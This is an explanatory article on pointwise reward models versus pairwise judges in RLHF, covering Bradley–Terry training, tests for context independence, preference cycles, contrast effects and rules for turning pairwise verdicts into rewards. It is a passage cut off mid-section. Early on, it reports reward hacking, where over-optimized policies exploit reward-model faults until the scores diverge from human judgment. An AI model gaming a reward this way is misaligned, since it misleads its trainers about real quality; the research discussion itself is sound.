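# Pointwise reward models, pairwise judges and context independence

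## Scoring one response or comparing two: the designs

A reward model is a machine-learning model that estimates how good another model's output is. Developers use reward models to train chat assistants. The reward model rates the assistant's responses, and a training algorithm adjusts the assistant to make highly rated responses more likely. The two main designs are pointwise reward models, which score one response at a time, and pairwise judges, which compare two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one. A pointwise score does not depend on any other response, a property called context independence. A pairwise judge can use details that are only apparent when the responses are side by side, but presenting them together can also cause errors, for instance when swapping their order changes the winner.

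Both designs were developed within reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) divides into three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then collect preferences between responses and train a reward model on them. Finally, they sample new responses from the language model being trained, usually called the policy, rate them with the reward model, and use reinforcement learning to raise the ratings. RLHF now shares the later stages of training with other methods, notably reinforcement learning on math and coding problems where a program can check the answer, and preferences are used where no such check exists.

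### From comparisons to a reward

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how OpenAI did this for InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT. About 40 contractors ranked between four and nine responses to a prompt. A ranking of nine responses yields 36 pairs, each with a winner and a loser. The contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time, so even a very good reward model will contradict many individual labels.

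The standard reason for collecting comparisons instead of absolute ratings is that people struggle to rate responses accurately and find it easier to pick the better of two (Dong, Xiong and colleagues, *RLHF Workflow*, 2024). However, a simple choice may hide how strong the preference was, as the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out. Language models can also supply the labels, far more cheaply than people can, but they may pass their own biases on to the reward model.

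The step from choices to scores usually relies on the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It gives each response y to a prompt x a score r(x, y), and makes the chance that one response beats another depend only on the gap between their scores:

P(y₁ beats y₂ | x) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Two responses with equal scores each win half the time. A lead of one point means a 73% chance of winning, and a lead of two points 88%. To fit the scores, developers minimize the following loss, averaged over all the pairs in the data:

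loss = −log σ(r(x, winner) − r(x, loser))

The loss on a pair is about 0.13 if the model scores the winner two points higher than the loser, and about 2.13 if it scores the winner two points lower. The larger loss produces a larger correction to the model's weights.

A scalar reward model is a language model fitted in this way. According to Lambert, the default design adds a small linear layer, the reward head, which turns the model's internal state at the last token into a single number. The training code runs the model once on the prompt with the winning response and once on the prompt with the losing response, then subtracts one score from the other. Only that subtraction involves both responses. **A scalar reward model therefore learns from pairs but scores each response on its own**, which is easy to miss because people often call Bradley–Terry training "pairwise."

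Because the reward model scores each response separately, OpenAI could score nine responses in nine passes and use those scores for all 36 comparisons. The loss depends only on the differences between scores, so adding five to the score of every response to a prompt doesn't change it. This makes the zero point arbitrary, and OpenAI set it by shifting the scores so that the responses its contractors had written averaged zero.

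The last step is reinforcement learning. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), which set the pattern for InstructGPT, trained a policy to summarize Reddit posts. The reward was the reward model's score minus a penalty for drifting from the policy's starting point. The penalty is there because the reward model only approximates human judgment. Human raters liked the summaries better after light optimization, but with more optimization their approval fell while the predicted preference did not fall with it. Eventually the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with human judgment. Reward hacking means raising the reward by exploiting faults in the judge without improving the response.

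### Rewards relative to a group

Most of the experiments that compare pointwise and pairwise judges use one particular algorithm for this last step, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. The older standard, proximal policy optimization (PPO), trains a second network, often about as large as the policy, to predict how much reward to expect. GRPO drops that network. For each prompt it samples a group of responses from the policy, scores them all, and measures each one against the group:

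advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Suppose four responses earn rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 6. The mean is 3 and the standard deviation is about 1.87, so the advantages are −1.07, −0.53, 0 and 1.60. Training makes the fourth response more likely and the first two less likely. *DeepSeekMath* notes that comparing rewards within a group suits reward models trained on comparisons. The arithmetic supports this, since adding a constant to all four rewards changes neither the advantages nor the Bradley–Terry loss.

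GRPO is therefore partly relative even when the judge is strictly pointwise. The third response above would score 3 in any group, but in a weaker group its advantage would have been positive. The judge scores each response without reading the others, and the comparison happens afterwards, when the advantages are computed. *OR Else* (2026) lists reward diversity among the factors that determine how informative the advantages are. If every response in the group gets the same score, all the advantages are zero and the policy learns nothing from that prompt.

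### Four designs

Judges differ in whether they read one response or two, and in whether they write an assessment before giving a number or label. These two choices give four designs. In the table, the comparator is the response that another response is compared against.

| Design | Input | Output | Comparator in training | Comparator at use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar reward model | Prompt and one response | One number from a reward head | In the loss, not in the input | Absent |
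| Pointwise generative judge | Prompt and one response | Text, usually an assessment followed by a score | Absent with rating data; with preference pairs, in the training signal but not in the input | Absent |
| Pairwise classifier | Prompt and two responses | A label, or the probability that the first response is better | In the input | In the input |
| Pairwise generative judge | Prompt and two responses | Text, usually an assessment followed by a verdict or two scores | In the input (an off-the-shelf judge may have no special training) | In the input |

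The last column has practical consequences. Jian, Ruan and colleagues (2025) object in *PaTaRM* that pairwise generative judges cannot evaluate a response on its own, and that reinforcement learning has to convert their verdicts into a reward for each response, which introduces error. Pointwise generative judges have a different weakness when their score is the probability they assign to a favorable label. *RRC* (2026) reports that this probability becomes nearly deterministic if the judge reasons in writing first, so responses of similar quality get nearly the same reward. Such small differences in reward leave little to learn from under GRPO.

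### Joint input is not written reasoning

The literature often fails to separate the form of a reward model's output from whether it scores responses independently. *RightDiff* (2026), for example, sorts its baselines into off-the-shelf language models prompted to compare two responses, scalar models, and generative reward models. This grouping is reasonable, but it makes the results hard to interpret. If a judge that reads both responses and writes an analysis beats a scalar model, the gain may come from the second response, the analysis, or both. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) avoid this problem in *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* by classifying reward models separately on each choice.

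A reward model can compare two responses without writing any reasoning, or write out its reasoning while scoring only one. *Let AI Entertain You* (Zeng, Yang and colleagues, 2023) describes a pairwise reward model used at Nextdoor, the neighborhood social network, to pick email subject lines that users would click on. It takes a post and two candidate lines and outputs only a single letter, "a" or "b". *Think Before You Score* (Bai, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes a judge of generated images that writes a list of criteria for the case at hand, checks the image against each one, and then gives a score. Its later training uses preference pairs, but it writes each evaluation without access to the other image. *IRPM* (2026) takes a similar approach to text, writing a critique of one response and then scoring it.

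Some experiments come close to varying one choice at a time. *ReinDriveGen* (2026), a project on generating driving scenes, compared two reward models for pictures of vehicles. Both used the same frozen image encoder, and neither produced written reasoning. The model that processed two pictures together predicted 95% of test preferences correctly, compared with 91% for a Bradley–Terry model that scored them separately. Joint input accounts for all or nearly all of that difference.

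Jian and colleagues compared two models that both score one response at a time, a scalar model and a generative judge. They trained both from the same 8-billion-parameter language model on the same data. On RewardBench, a collection of response pairs with known winners, the scalar model did slightly better, 86.3% to 84.3%. On RMBench, which varies the style of the responses to test whether the judge can look past it, the generative judge led by 78.7% to 70.3%. (The generative judge also writes its own scoring criteria, so not all of the difference is due to reasoning.) If a pairwise generative judge beats a scalar model by eight points, that gap alone doesn't show that comparing responses helps, since a generative judge can gain as much without comparing them.

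### How the pairwise design developed

In an early side-by-side test at Google, Zhao, Joshi and colleagues (2023, *SLiC-HF*) trained two 11-billion-parameter judges on 64,000 human preferences between summaries. The pointwise judge read a post and one summary and output "Good" or "Bad", and the probability of "Good" was its score. The pairwise judge read the post and two summaries and output "A" or "B". The pairwise judge agreed with held-out human preferences 73.23% of the time, compared with 71.34% for the pointwise judge.

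The gap is small, and the two judges differed in more than their input. To train the pointwise judge, the team labeled every winning summary "Good" and every losing one "Bad," so a good summary that lost to a better one was labeled "Bad." A Bradley–Terry model does not have this problem. The team then used each judge to rank a policy's own summaries and trained the policy to favor the winners. Human raters preferred the policy trained with the pairwise judge to OpenAI's earlier summarization policy 66% of the time, and the one trained with the pointwise judge 56% of the time. Only the first result was statistically significant. This suggests that the pairwise judge produced the better policy, but the comparison between the two policies is indirect.

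A month later, Jiang, Ren and Lin (2023) made the fuller argument for reading responses together in *LLM-Blender*. They wanted to pick the best of 11 language models' answers to each prompt. They argued that good models' answers differ only subtly, sometimes by a few important words, and that even people find such answers hard to grade without comparing them directly. Their ranker, better known as PairRM, encodes the prompt and both answers as one sequence, so the network can relate any word of one answer to any word of the other. It outputs a score for each answer, but both scores apply only to that pair.

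Jiang and colleagues also faced two common problems with the pairwise design. The verdict could change when the order of the two answers was swapped, so they shuffled the order during training to make the model more consistent. The number of comparisons also grows with the square of the number of answers. Comparing 11 answers in both orders means running the model 110 times, while a pointwise model runs 11 times. They offered a knockout procedure that needs ten comparisons, but it finds only a best answer, not a full ranking.

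*RLHF Workflow* brought the pairwise classifier and the scalar model together on equal terms. Dong and colleagues trained both from the same 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on the same mixture of preference data. The pairwise version reads the prompt and two responses, labeled A and B in random order, and the team took the probability of the token "A" divided by the combined probability of "A" and "B" as the chance that the first response is better. On RewardBench the results were these:

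| Category | Scalar model | Pairwise classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 99.4% | 98.3% |
| Difficult chat | 65.1% | 65.8% |
| Safety | 87.8% | 89.7% |
| Reasoning (math and code) | 86.4% | 94.7% |

Only the last row shows a large gap. This may be because two attempts at the same problem differ at a particular step, and a model that reads both can find that step, but the experiment does not test this explanation.

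Dong and colleagues nevertheless used the scalar model to train a policy. Ranking n responses with it takes n evaluations, and it was about as accurate as the pairwise model except on reasoning. In early runs, they had also noticed their policies learning to write longer and longer responses. With a scalar reward, they could subtract a length penalty from each response's score, which is harder to do when the judge gives only the odds for a pair.

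## What context independence means and what it rules out

A pairwise judge compares responses two at a time, but a single score per response can sometimes reproduce all of its verdicts. Some short algebra shows when this is possible.

### Order, score and comparator

Let J(a, b) be the probability that a judge picks response a when a comes first and b second. J(b, a) is then the probability that it picks b when b comes first. If order made no difference, these two probabilities would add up to one. The position effect is the amount by which they miss:

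position effect = J(a, b) + J(b, a) − 1

Suppose the judge picks response a 80% of the time when a comes first, and picks response b 40% of the time when b comes first. The position effect is 0.2, so each response wins 20 percentage points more often when it comes first than when it comes second. A judge that always picks whichever response comes first has a position effect of 1.

Running the judge in both orders and averaging gives a probability that favors neither slot:

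P(a, b) = ½ [J(a, b) + 1 − J(b, a)]

In the example, a wins 80% of the time from the first slot and 60% from the second, so P(a, b) is 0.7. The next step is to convert this to log-odds, L(a, b) = ln[P(a, b) / P(b, a)], which come to 0.85. Log-odds are convenient because the Bradley–Terry model sets them equal to the gap between two scores. For any judge, they split into such a gap and a remainder:

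L(a, b) = r(a) − r(b) + c(a, b)

Here r(a) is the average of a's log-odds against all the responses under comparison, counting zero for a against itself. The remainder c(a, b) is specific to the pair. If it is positive, a does better against b than their results against the whole set would predict. Without a rule for r, we could split the same log-odds between r and c in many ways. Using the average fixes the split and minimizes the sum of the squared remainders.

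Log-odds are infinite if a judge picks the same response every time in both orders, so the probabilities from very confident judges need some smoothing. Averaging the probabilities from the two orders can also leave a trace of the position effect in c. For example, if a judge adds one point of log-odds to whichever response comes first, and three responses should score 2, 1 and 0, the remainders are about 0.02 in size. Averaging the log-odds instead would remove this trace completely.

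### The three-response test

The judge's verdicts are context independent if c is zero for every pair. This happens exactly when, for any three responses a, b and z,

L(a, b) + L(b, z) + L(z, a) = 0

If c is zero everywhere, the sum is (r(a) − r(b)) + (r(b) − r(z)) + (r(z) − r(a)), which is zero. Conversely, suppose the sum is zero for every triple. Pick any response z as a reference and give each response the score s(a) = L(a, z). Since L(z, a) = −L(a, z), rearranging the equation gives L(a, b) = s(a) − s(b). Taking r = s therefore makes c zero everywhere.

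In the psychology of choice, R. Duncan Luce proposed a similar idea in 1959: the odds of choosing one option over another should not depend on what else is available. People who choose tea twice as often as coffee should still do so after someone adds juice to the menu. Under this choice axiom, each option has a fixed strength, and the chance of choosing it is its strength divided by the total strength of all the available options. With two options, and strengths equal to e^r, this rule is the Bradley–Terry model.

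Alós-Ferrer and Mihm (2024) point out in *A Characterization of the Luce Choice Rule for an Arbitrary Collection* that the axiom itself does not constrain a judge that only ever sees pairs. The matching condition for pairs is the Luce product rule. It requires the probabilities that a beats b, b beats z and z beats a to have the same product as the probabilities that a beats z, z beats b and b beats a. Taking logarithms turns this into the equation above.

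Alós-Ferrer and Mihm prove a general version, in which the two products must match around every loop of comparisons in the data. If the data cover every pair, checking the triples is enough. If the data contain no loops, any set of probabilities fits the rule. A preference dataset with a single pair of responses for each prompt has no loops, so nobody can tell from its labels whether one score per response is adequate. Rankings have a related limitation. When an OpenAI contractor ranked nine responses, the format prevented that contractor's labels from containing a cycle.

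A scalar reward model passes the test by construction. It computes r(a) without using b, so J(a, b) = σ(r(a) − r(b)) and J(b, a) = 1 − J(a, b), which makes the position effect zero. The log-odds are a difference between two scores, so c is zero too. Both results hold before and after training, regardless of the quality of the training data. A pairwise judge might happen to satisfy both conditions, but its design doesn't guarantee either. Running it in both orders corrects for the position effect but leaves c essentially unchanged.

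A consistent ranking isn't enough to pass the test. If A beats B 70% of the time and B beats C 70% of the time, a scalar model has to predict that A beats C 84% of the time. A judge that reports 70% for every preference, however strong, ranks the three responses consistently but fails because it reports 70% for A over C.

### A cycle that no scores can fit

Suppose a judge, after averaging over both orders, picks A over B, B over C and C over A, each 70% of the time. Each of the three log-odds is 0.85, so their sum is 2.54 instead of zero. Every response has one favorable matchup and one equally unfavorable one, so its average log-odds is zero and c accounts for the entire pattern.

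A scalar model trained on these verdicts learns equal scores for all three responses. Raising A's score would improve the prediction for A against B but worsen the prediction for C against A. When the scores are equal, these two effects cancel, and because the loss is convex, no other set of scores gives a lower loss. The model then predicts 50% for every pair, for a loss of ln 2 = 0.693 per comparison. A pairwise judge can predict 70%, which reduces the loss to −0.7 ln 0.7 − 0.3 ln 0.3 = 0.611. A larger network or more data would not close this gap. The pairwise judge can also predict the winner correctly 70% of the time. A scalar model that ranked the responses A, B, C would be right 70% of the time on two of the pairs and 30% on the third, or 57% overall.

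The outcome also depends on which pairs the labelers see. If they compare only A with B and B with C, a scalar model fits the labels perfectly, with A 0.85 above B and B 0.85 above C. It then predicts that A beats C 84% of the time, although the judge would have picked C 70% of the time. So although a scalar model scores each response without a comparator, its scores can still depend on which comparators appeared in its training data.

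Cycles also make it harder to pick a winner. If A meets B and the winner meets C, then C wins overall 58% of the time, and A and B 21% each. The response that enters last has the advantage. The knockout procedure Jiang and colleagues offered for PairRM would have this weakness whenever the judge's verdicts formed a cycle.

### Where cycles come from

Sensible rules for comparing pairs can produce a cycle. Tversky (1969), in *Intransitivity of Preferences*, describes an employer who cares most about intelligence but knows that the test scores are imprecise. If two applicants' scores differ by more than three points, the employer chooses the higher scorer, and otherwise the more experienced applicant. Suppose the second of three applicants scores two points higher than the first but has less experience, and the third differs from the second in the same way. The first beats the second and the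 second beats the third on experience, but the third beats the first on intelligence because their scores differ by four points. A judge told to prefer the more accurate response, and to go by clarity when accuracy is about equal, could produce a cycle in the same way.

Tversky set this rule within a more general theory of two ways to choose, which closely match pointwise and pairwise judging. The first adds up each option's merits separately and compares the totals. The second compares the options feature by feature, converts each gap into an advantage for one side, and adds up the advantages. The two methods agree if each advantage is proportional to the gap, but they can disagree if it is not, for example because small gaps count for almost nothing. Tversky proved that with three or more features, feature-by-feature comparison avoids cycles only if every conversion is proportional, in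 which case one score per option would give the same choices. If any conversion is not proportional, there is a cycle somewhere among the possible options, although a given sample may not contain it.

Tversky also tried to produce cycles in people's choices. He used five gambles, ranging from a 7-in-24 chance of $5.00 to an 11-in-24 chance of $4.00. Each gamble was on a card that showed the payoff as a number and the odds as a shaded part of a disc, so small differences in the odds were hard to see. From 18 Harvard undergraduates, he selected eight who seemed likely to form cycles, and each chose between every pair of gambles 20 times over five weeks. One of them chose the $5.00 gamble over the $4.50 gamble 70% of the time, the $4.50 over the $4.00 60% of the time, and the $4.00 over the $5.00 85% of the time. Six of the eight departed from a consistent order, five of them by a statistically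 significant margin.

He picked both the gambles and the participants to bring out the effect, so the experiment shows that cycles can occur but not how common they are. Even whether it shows that cycles can occur is contested. Ranyard and Taylor, in *Intransitivity and transitivity of preferences*, report that early replications agreed with him but later work cast doubt on the strength of the evidence. Birnbaum and Gutierrez (2007), in *Testing for intransitivity of preferences predicted by a lexicographic semi-order*, trace the controversy to his statistics, which did not allow each participant to have a different true order of preference. Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober, in *Transitivity of Preferences*, reanalyzed his data and concluded that unambiguous evidence of cycles was still lacking.

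Cycles can also appear when each judgment follows a consistent ranking. Suppose three labelers rank three responses, from best to worst, as A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. One person whose ranking shifted among these three orders would produce the same figures. So when labels are pooled, a nonzero c may reflect disagreement between people rather than any influence of the comparator.

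### Two kinds of contrast effect

A contrast effect is a change in how a judge values a response, caused by showing another response beside it. There are two kinds, and the three-response test can detect only one.

In a pair-specific contrast effect, the value of a response depends on which response it is compared with. A plain paragraph might seem careless beside an answer with neat headings but adequate beside another plain paragraph. If such shifts don't amount to a fixed adjustment for each response, they make c nonzero.

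In a reweighting effect, adding any second response for comparison changes how much weight a judge gives each feature. For example, a judge might give accuracy a weight of 1 and polish a weight of 3 when it scores one response alone, but give accuracy 3 and polish 1 when it compares two.

| Response | Accuracy | Polish | Score when seen alone | Score when seen in a pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 | 7 | 5 |
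| B | 2 | 1 | 5 | 7 |
| C | 3 | 0 | 3 | 9 |

The ranking reverses. Yet if the log-odds follow the last column, B leads A by 2, C leads B by 2 and C leads A by 4. The first two leads add up to the third, so c is zero for every pair. We can detect the change only by also asking the judge about single responses. The same is true of a judge that exaggerates every difference in proportion, since doubling all the scores also leaves c at zero.

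The best-known human example of reweighting comes from Hsee (1996), in *The Evaluability Hypothesis*. He asked 116 students to imagine that they were music majors shopping for a used music dictionary. One dictionary had 10,000 entries and looked like new. The other had 20,000 entries and a torn cover. Some students saw both, and others saw only one. Read the Sequences, a collection of essays on rationality, gives the average prices they were willing to pay:

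| Dictionary | Seen alone | Seen side by side |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 entries, like new | $24 | $19 |
| 20,000 entries, torn cover | $20 | $27 |

Hsee explained the reversal by how easy each feature is to judge in isolation. Anyone can see that a torn cover is bad, but few students know whether 10,000 entries is a lot for a music dictionary. Seeing a dictionary with 20,000 entries next to it gives them a comparison. The reversal was highly significant, although the $4 gap between the dictionaries seen alone was not (p = 0.1). In a second study, about hiring a programmer, students who saw only the candidate with high grades offered significantly more than students who saw only the one with more experience. Students who saw both leaned toward the more experienced candidate.

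A scalar reward model inherits reweighting from its labels. If labelers compare responses side by side and follow the last column of the A, B, C table, the model learns scores of 5, 7 and 9, up to an added constant. Its position effect and c are both zero, but it still learns the weights people use when comparing two responses. To get the weights people use when judging a single response, developers would have to collect labels from people who saw only one.

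### Should a score ignore the comparator?

The case for context independence starts from what the reward is for. Its premises are roughly these:

1. A reward should measure how good a response is for the person who receives it.
2. That person usually receives one response and never sees the alternative.
3. How good the response is for that person therefore doesn't depend on the alternative.
4. A reward should depend only on what makes the response good.

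It follows that the reward for a response should be the same whatever the comparator.

The first premise suits a chat assistant, but not every use of a judge. For example, a system that generates ten drafts and shows the user the best one only needs the right ranking. The second premise is true of most conversations, but a user who asks for another attempt or has just tried a rival assistant can compare responses.

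*Distinction Bias* (Hsee and Zhang, 2004) provides evidence that the mismatch between comparing options and experiencing one of them can matter. Students imagined trying to sell a book of their own poems and rated how happy they would be, from 1 to 9, at different sales figures. Some rated four figures together, while others saw only one.

| Copies sold | Happiness, all figures seen together | Happiness, one figure seen |
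|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.66 | 2.18 |
| 80 | 3.34 | 7.14 |
| 160 | 6.26 | 7.57 |
| 240 | 8.54 | 7.86 |

Students who saw all the sales figures expected to be much happier selling 240 copies than 80, while those who saw only one figure were about equally happy with either. Selling nothing was bad in both conditions. Hsee and Zhang call this tendency to overestimate differences in degree distinction bias. A judge with the same bias would reward small differences in, say, thoroughness that no user reading a single response would notice.

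Their chocolate study tested real experiences instead of imagined ones. Participants could write about a failure while eating a 15-gram chocolate, or about a success while eating a 5-gram one. About two-thirds chose the failure and the larger chocolate. But among people who were given one combination without knowing of the other, those who wrote about a success were much happier than those who wrote about a failure, at 2.41 against −0.71 on a scale from −4 to 4. Anvari, Olsen and colleagues later repeated two of the original experiments in *Misprediction of affective outcomes due to different evaluation modes* and reproduced the book-sales result. However, FORRT's *Distinction Bias*, an entry in a catalog of replications, lists the overall outcome as mixed.

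The case against ignoring the comparator is that some qualities, such as the number of entries in a dictionary, are hard to judge alone. Hsee (1998) found that people who saw only one set of dishes valued a set of 24 intact pieces more highly than a set containing the same 24, seven more intact pieces and some broken ones. When people saw both sets, they valued the larger one more highly. The larger set includes everything in the smaller one, so viewing the sets separately led people to value the worse option more highly.

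Tversky gave reasons why comparing two options can be easier than scoring each separately. If one option is slightly better in every respect, comparing them feature by feature makes this obvious, but it may be hard to see from two separate totals. Features on which the options are equal can be ignored. It is also simpler to compare two people's intelligence than to work out how much intelligence makes up for a lack of emotional stability. He therefore doubted that cyclic preferences are necessarily irrational. If careful evaluation takes a lot of effort and is prone to error, a method that occasionally produces a cycle may still lead to better choices overall.

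Knowing the range of an attribute can also supply a missing scale, without a comparator. *Preference Reversals Between Joint and Separate Evaluations of Options* (Hsee, Loewenstein and colleagues, 1999) describes an experiment with two CD players. One had less sound distortion, and the other held more discs. Students who saw both were willing to pay more for the one with better sound. Among students who saw only one, those shown the larger-capacity player were willing to pay more, $256 against $212. Other students were also told the range of distortion on the market. Those who saw only one player were then willing to pay $222 for the better sound and $177 for the larger capacity, in line with the students who saw both.

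In the same paper, students rated an applicant out of 10 based on a score from an unfamiliar exam. They gave 5.13 for a score of 1,100 and 5.84 for 1,400. When Hsee and colleagues told them that scores ran from 1,100 to 1,400, the ratings spread out to 3.04 and 8.30. This suggests that a pointwise judge might gain much of the benefit of comparison from a good description of weak and strong responses. Without one, its scores may bunch together.

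According to Chicago Booth's *Weighing the Options*, people judging one option alone compare it with what they take to be average for its category. When a second option is present, they compare it with that option instead. A pointwise judge arguably also compares each response with a standard, one it learned in training. Context independence guarantees that this standard stays the same whichever rival response is available.

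The fourth premise is the weakest part of the argument for independence. Whether a proof is correct doesn't depend on any other proof, but reading a second one may still help a judge assess the first. The premises support a target that doesn't depend on the comparator, but they don't show that a judge should avoid looking at a comparator when estimating that target. The strength of this objection depends on the task. Hsee and Zhang themselves recommend side-by-side evaluation for a college that wants the applicants with the most academic potential, and separate evaluation for choosing something that people will experience on its own. By that reasoning, comparison helps most when judging correctness, and distinction bias is most worrying when judging tone, length and style.

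### Why verdicts alone cannot settle it

A position effect is a fault in any task, because the order of two responses contains no information about their quality when it is random. Anyone can measure the effect by swapping the responses. A nonzero c is harder to interpret. Suppose a judge picks B over A 90% of the time, but splits evenly between A and C and between B and C. The log-odds around the triple sum to 2.2, so no set of scores can fit all three probabilities.

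A may contain a sign error. B follows the same steps with the right sign, which makes the error easy to spot, while C solves the problem by another route and doesn't reveal it. In that case, the 90% preference for B over A is sound, and the judge's mistake is the even split between A and C. Alternatively, A and B may be equally correct, but B's neat layout makes A look sloppy. In that case, the 90% preference is the mistake. The verdicts are the same either way, so someone has to check whether A is correct to tell which explanation is right.

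Consistent verdicts can still be wrong. A judge that always preferred the longer response would give the same answer in either order, and its preferences would never form a cycle, but it would be wrong whenever the shorter response was better. Likewise, the dictionary prices show that people weigh features differently when they see two options together, but not which set of weights is better. For Hsee and Zhang, a reversal between joint and separate evaluation shows only that preferences are unstable. To call one of those preferences a mistake, they needed another measure, and in the chocolate study they used how happy people actually were.

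Reward models need a similar outside standard. For math and code, this can be a known answer or a set of tests that the judge doesn't see. Researchers can also plant an error in one response, or add a feature irrelevant to quality, and check whether the verdict changes only when it should. For tone or helpfulness, where no answer key exists, the closest equivalent to the chocolate study would be ratings from users who each received a single response.

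## Turning comparisons into a reward

A policy update needs one number for each response, but a pairwise judge only compares pairs, so developers need a rule for which others to compare each response with and how to combine the results. The rule affects how much compute training takes and can change which response gets the highest reward. As before, P(a, b) is the probability that response a beats response b, averaged over both presentation orders.

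### A fixed anchor

The simplest rule compares every response to a prompt with the same comparator, the anchor z:

reward(a) = P(a, z)

Comparing each response with a single anchor takes eight judgments for eight responses. The anchor can be a stored response or one written by the policy. *RRC* describes a version in which the current policy produces the anchor by greedy decoding, taking the most likely token at every step. That anchor is the same for the whole group but changes during training.

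If the judge follows the Bradley–Terry model, P(a, z) rises with a's score, so every anchor produces the same ranking. The gaps between rewards do depend on the anchor. Here are the rewards for three responses with scores of 2, 1 and 0, and the advantages that GRPO would compute from them:

| Anchor's score | Rewards | Advantages |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.047, 0.018, 0.007 | 1.36, −0.35, −1.01 |
| 1 | 0.731, 0.500, 0.269 | 1.22, 0, −1.22 |
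| −3 | 0.993, 0.982, 0.953 | 1.01, 0.35, −1.36 |

A strong anchor makes the middle response less likely after the update, and a weak anchor makes it more likely. With either anchor, the rewards span about four percentage points, so a two-point error in the judge's probabilities matters as much as a real difference in quality. Dividing by the standard deviation magnifies both.

*ArenaRL* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which presents a training method from Alibaba, raises another objection. Comparing each response with an anchor shows how far it beats or falls short of the anchor, but can miss subtle differences between two responses that are never compared directly.

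### All pairs, or one random pivot

The most thorough rule compares every response with every other one in its group. The reward is the group win rate, where n is the size of the group:

reward(a) = [sum of P(a, b) over all other responses b] / (n − 1)

Eight responses form 28 pairs. *Pref-GRPO* (2025) uses this rule to train image generators.

Every win for one response is a loss for another, so the win rates in a group always average 0.5. The average reward can't rise however much the policy improves, so developers have to track progress in some other way. Gao, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament*, also derive that when a win rate is added to an ordinary pointwise reward, GRPO amplifies the win-rate part by n/(n − 1), where n is the number of responses in the group. That is a 14% increase in a group of eight and a doubling in a group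 of two.

Jia, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Writing-Zero*, proposed a cheaper rule for training models on creative writing, called bootstrapped relative policy optimization (BRPO). It draws one response from the group at random, the pivot, and compares the others with it:

reward(a) = +1 if a beats the pivot, −1 otherwise

This takes seven judgments for a group of eight. BRPO uses the rewards directly as advantages, without GRPO's normalization. One random response beats another half the time, so the rewards average about zero anyway. (If the judge votes twice, a response must win both votes to earn +1. An evenly matched response then earns −1 three times in four if the votes are independent, and the average drops below zero.)

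A response's reward, averaged over all the pivots it could face, is twice its group win rate minus one. BRPO is therefore a noisy sample of the all-pairs rule. Within a group, though, it gives the same reward to every response that beats the pivot, and likewise to every response that loses to it, however much those responses differ.

An unusually good or bad pivot gives nearly every response the same reward. Jia and colleagues discard a prompt when this happens, which in a group of 16 means that at least 13 results agree. If the judge's verdicts followed a strict ranking, about four in ten random pivots would be extreme enough to cause a discard, and generating the unused responses would offset some of the savings on judgments. Jia and colleagues had considered using a good response from an earlier round as the comparator, but found that the policy soon produced better ones.

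### Knockout tournaments

A knockout compares responses in pairs and advances only the winners, so eight responses need seven matches. *Reward Reasoning Model* (2025) uses knockouts to select the best response, but not to train a policy. For training, it draws four random opponents for each of eight responses and converts the 32 match results into Elo ratings, which are also used to rank chess players. That is more than the 28 matches needed to compare every pair once, but because the same pair can come up twice, the 32 matches cover only about 23 of the 28 pairs on average.

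A knockout tournament ranks the losing responses poorly. Even with an error-free judge and a random draw, half the responses are eliminated in the first round. In a group of eight, the second-best response misses the final three times in seven because it meets the best one earlier. If only the winner matters, a knockout loses little accuracy. When the team's 32-billion-parameter judge picked among eight answers to math problems, a knockout chose a correct answer 90.0% of the time, compared with 90.3% for Elo ratings.

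Zhang and colleagues adapted the knockout for training by adding a seeding round. They first compare seven responses with a greedily decoded eighth, then use the results to keep strong responses apart in the early rounds. Average scores from earlier matches break ties between responses that leave in the same round. The whole procedure takes 14 comparisons. It converts the final ranks, with 0 for the best response, into rewards:

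reward(a) = 1 − rank(a) / (n − 1)

They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on travel planning with several of these rules, in groups of eight, and measured how often the results beat a set of reference answers:

| Rule | Comparisons | Win rate after training |
|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | – | 16.4% |
| Anchor | 7 | 27.8% |
| Double elimination, random draw | 14 | 30.2% |
| Seeded knockout | 14 | 32.5% |
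| All pairs | 28 | 32.9% |

The seeded knockout nearly matched the all-pairs rule with half the compute. It did better on two of the five types of task, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to the seeding. Noise is an equally plausible explanation, since the figures have no error bars. The all-pairs rule's five-point lead over the anchor is better evidence that comparing against a single anchor loses useful information.

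One argument for ranking is that pointwise scores bunch together as a policy improves. Zhang and colleagues argue that GRPO then magnifies the judge's noise, because it divides by a tiny standard deviation. Rank-based rewards never bunch together, but with eight responses their advantages always run from 1.53 down to −1.53, even when the responses are equally good and the ranking is pure chance. *ArenaFlow* (2026) uses the same seeded knockout and formula.

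Other designs make the result depend less on which opponents a response faces. *Tournament-GRPO* (2026) shuffles the responses, runs several tournaments and adds up the results. *Reasoning Arena* (2026) compares each response with the current best, median and worst ones as soon as the policy finishes writing it, which takes 18 judgments for eight responses. A raw win rate would still depend partly on the opponents, so the method fits Bradley–Terry scores to the results. This corrects for their strength, but it also forces the verdicts back into one score per response.

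### Self-play

Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, start from the goal of training instead of from a reward formula. They look for a policy that no other policy beats on average:

π* = the policy π that maximizes the minimum, over all rivals π′, of P(π beats π′)

Here P(π beats π′) is the chance that a response drawn from π beats one drawn from π′. In game theory this is a Nash equilibrium, where neither player can gain by changing strategy. One always exists, even when the judge's preferences form a cycle, because a policy can mix several responses. When a single score per response explains all the preferences, the equilibrium is the policy that gives the highest-scoring response.

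To approach this goal, Munos and colleagues pair each response with one from an opponent policy:

reward(a) = P(a, b) − ½, where b comes from the opponent

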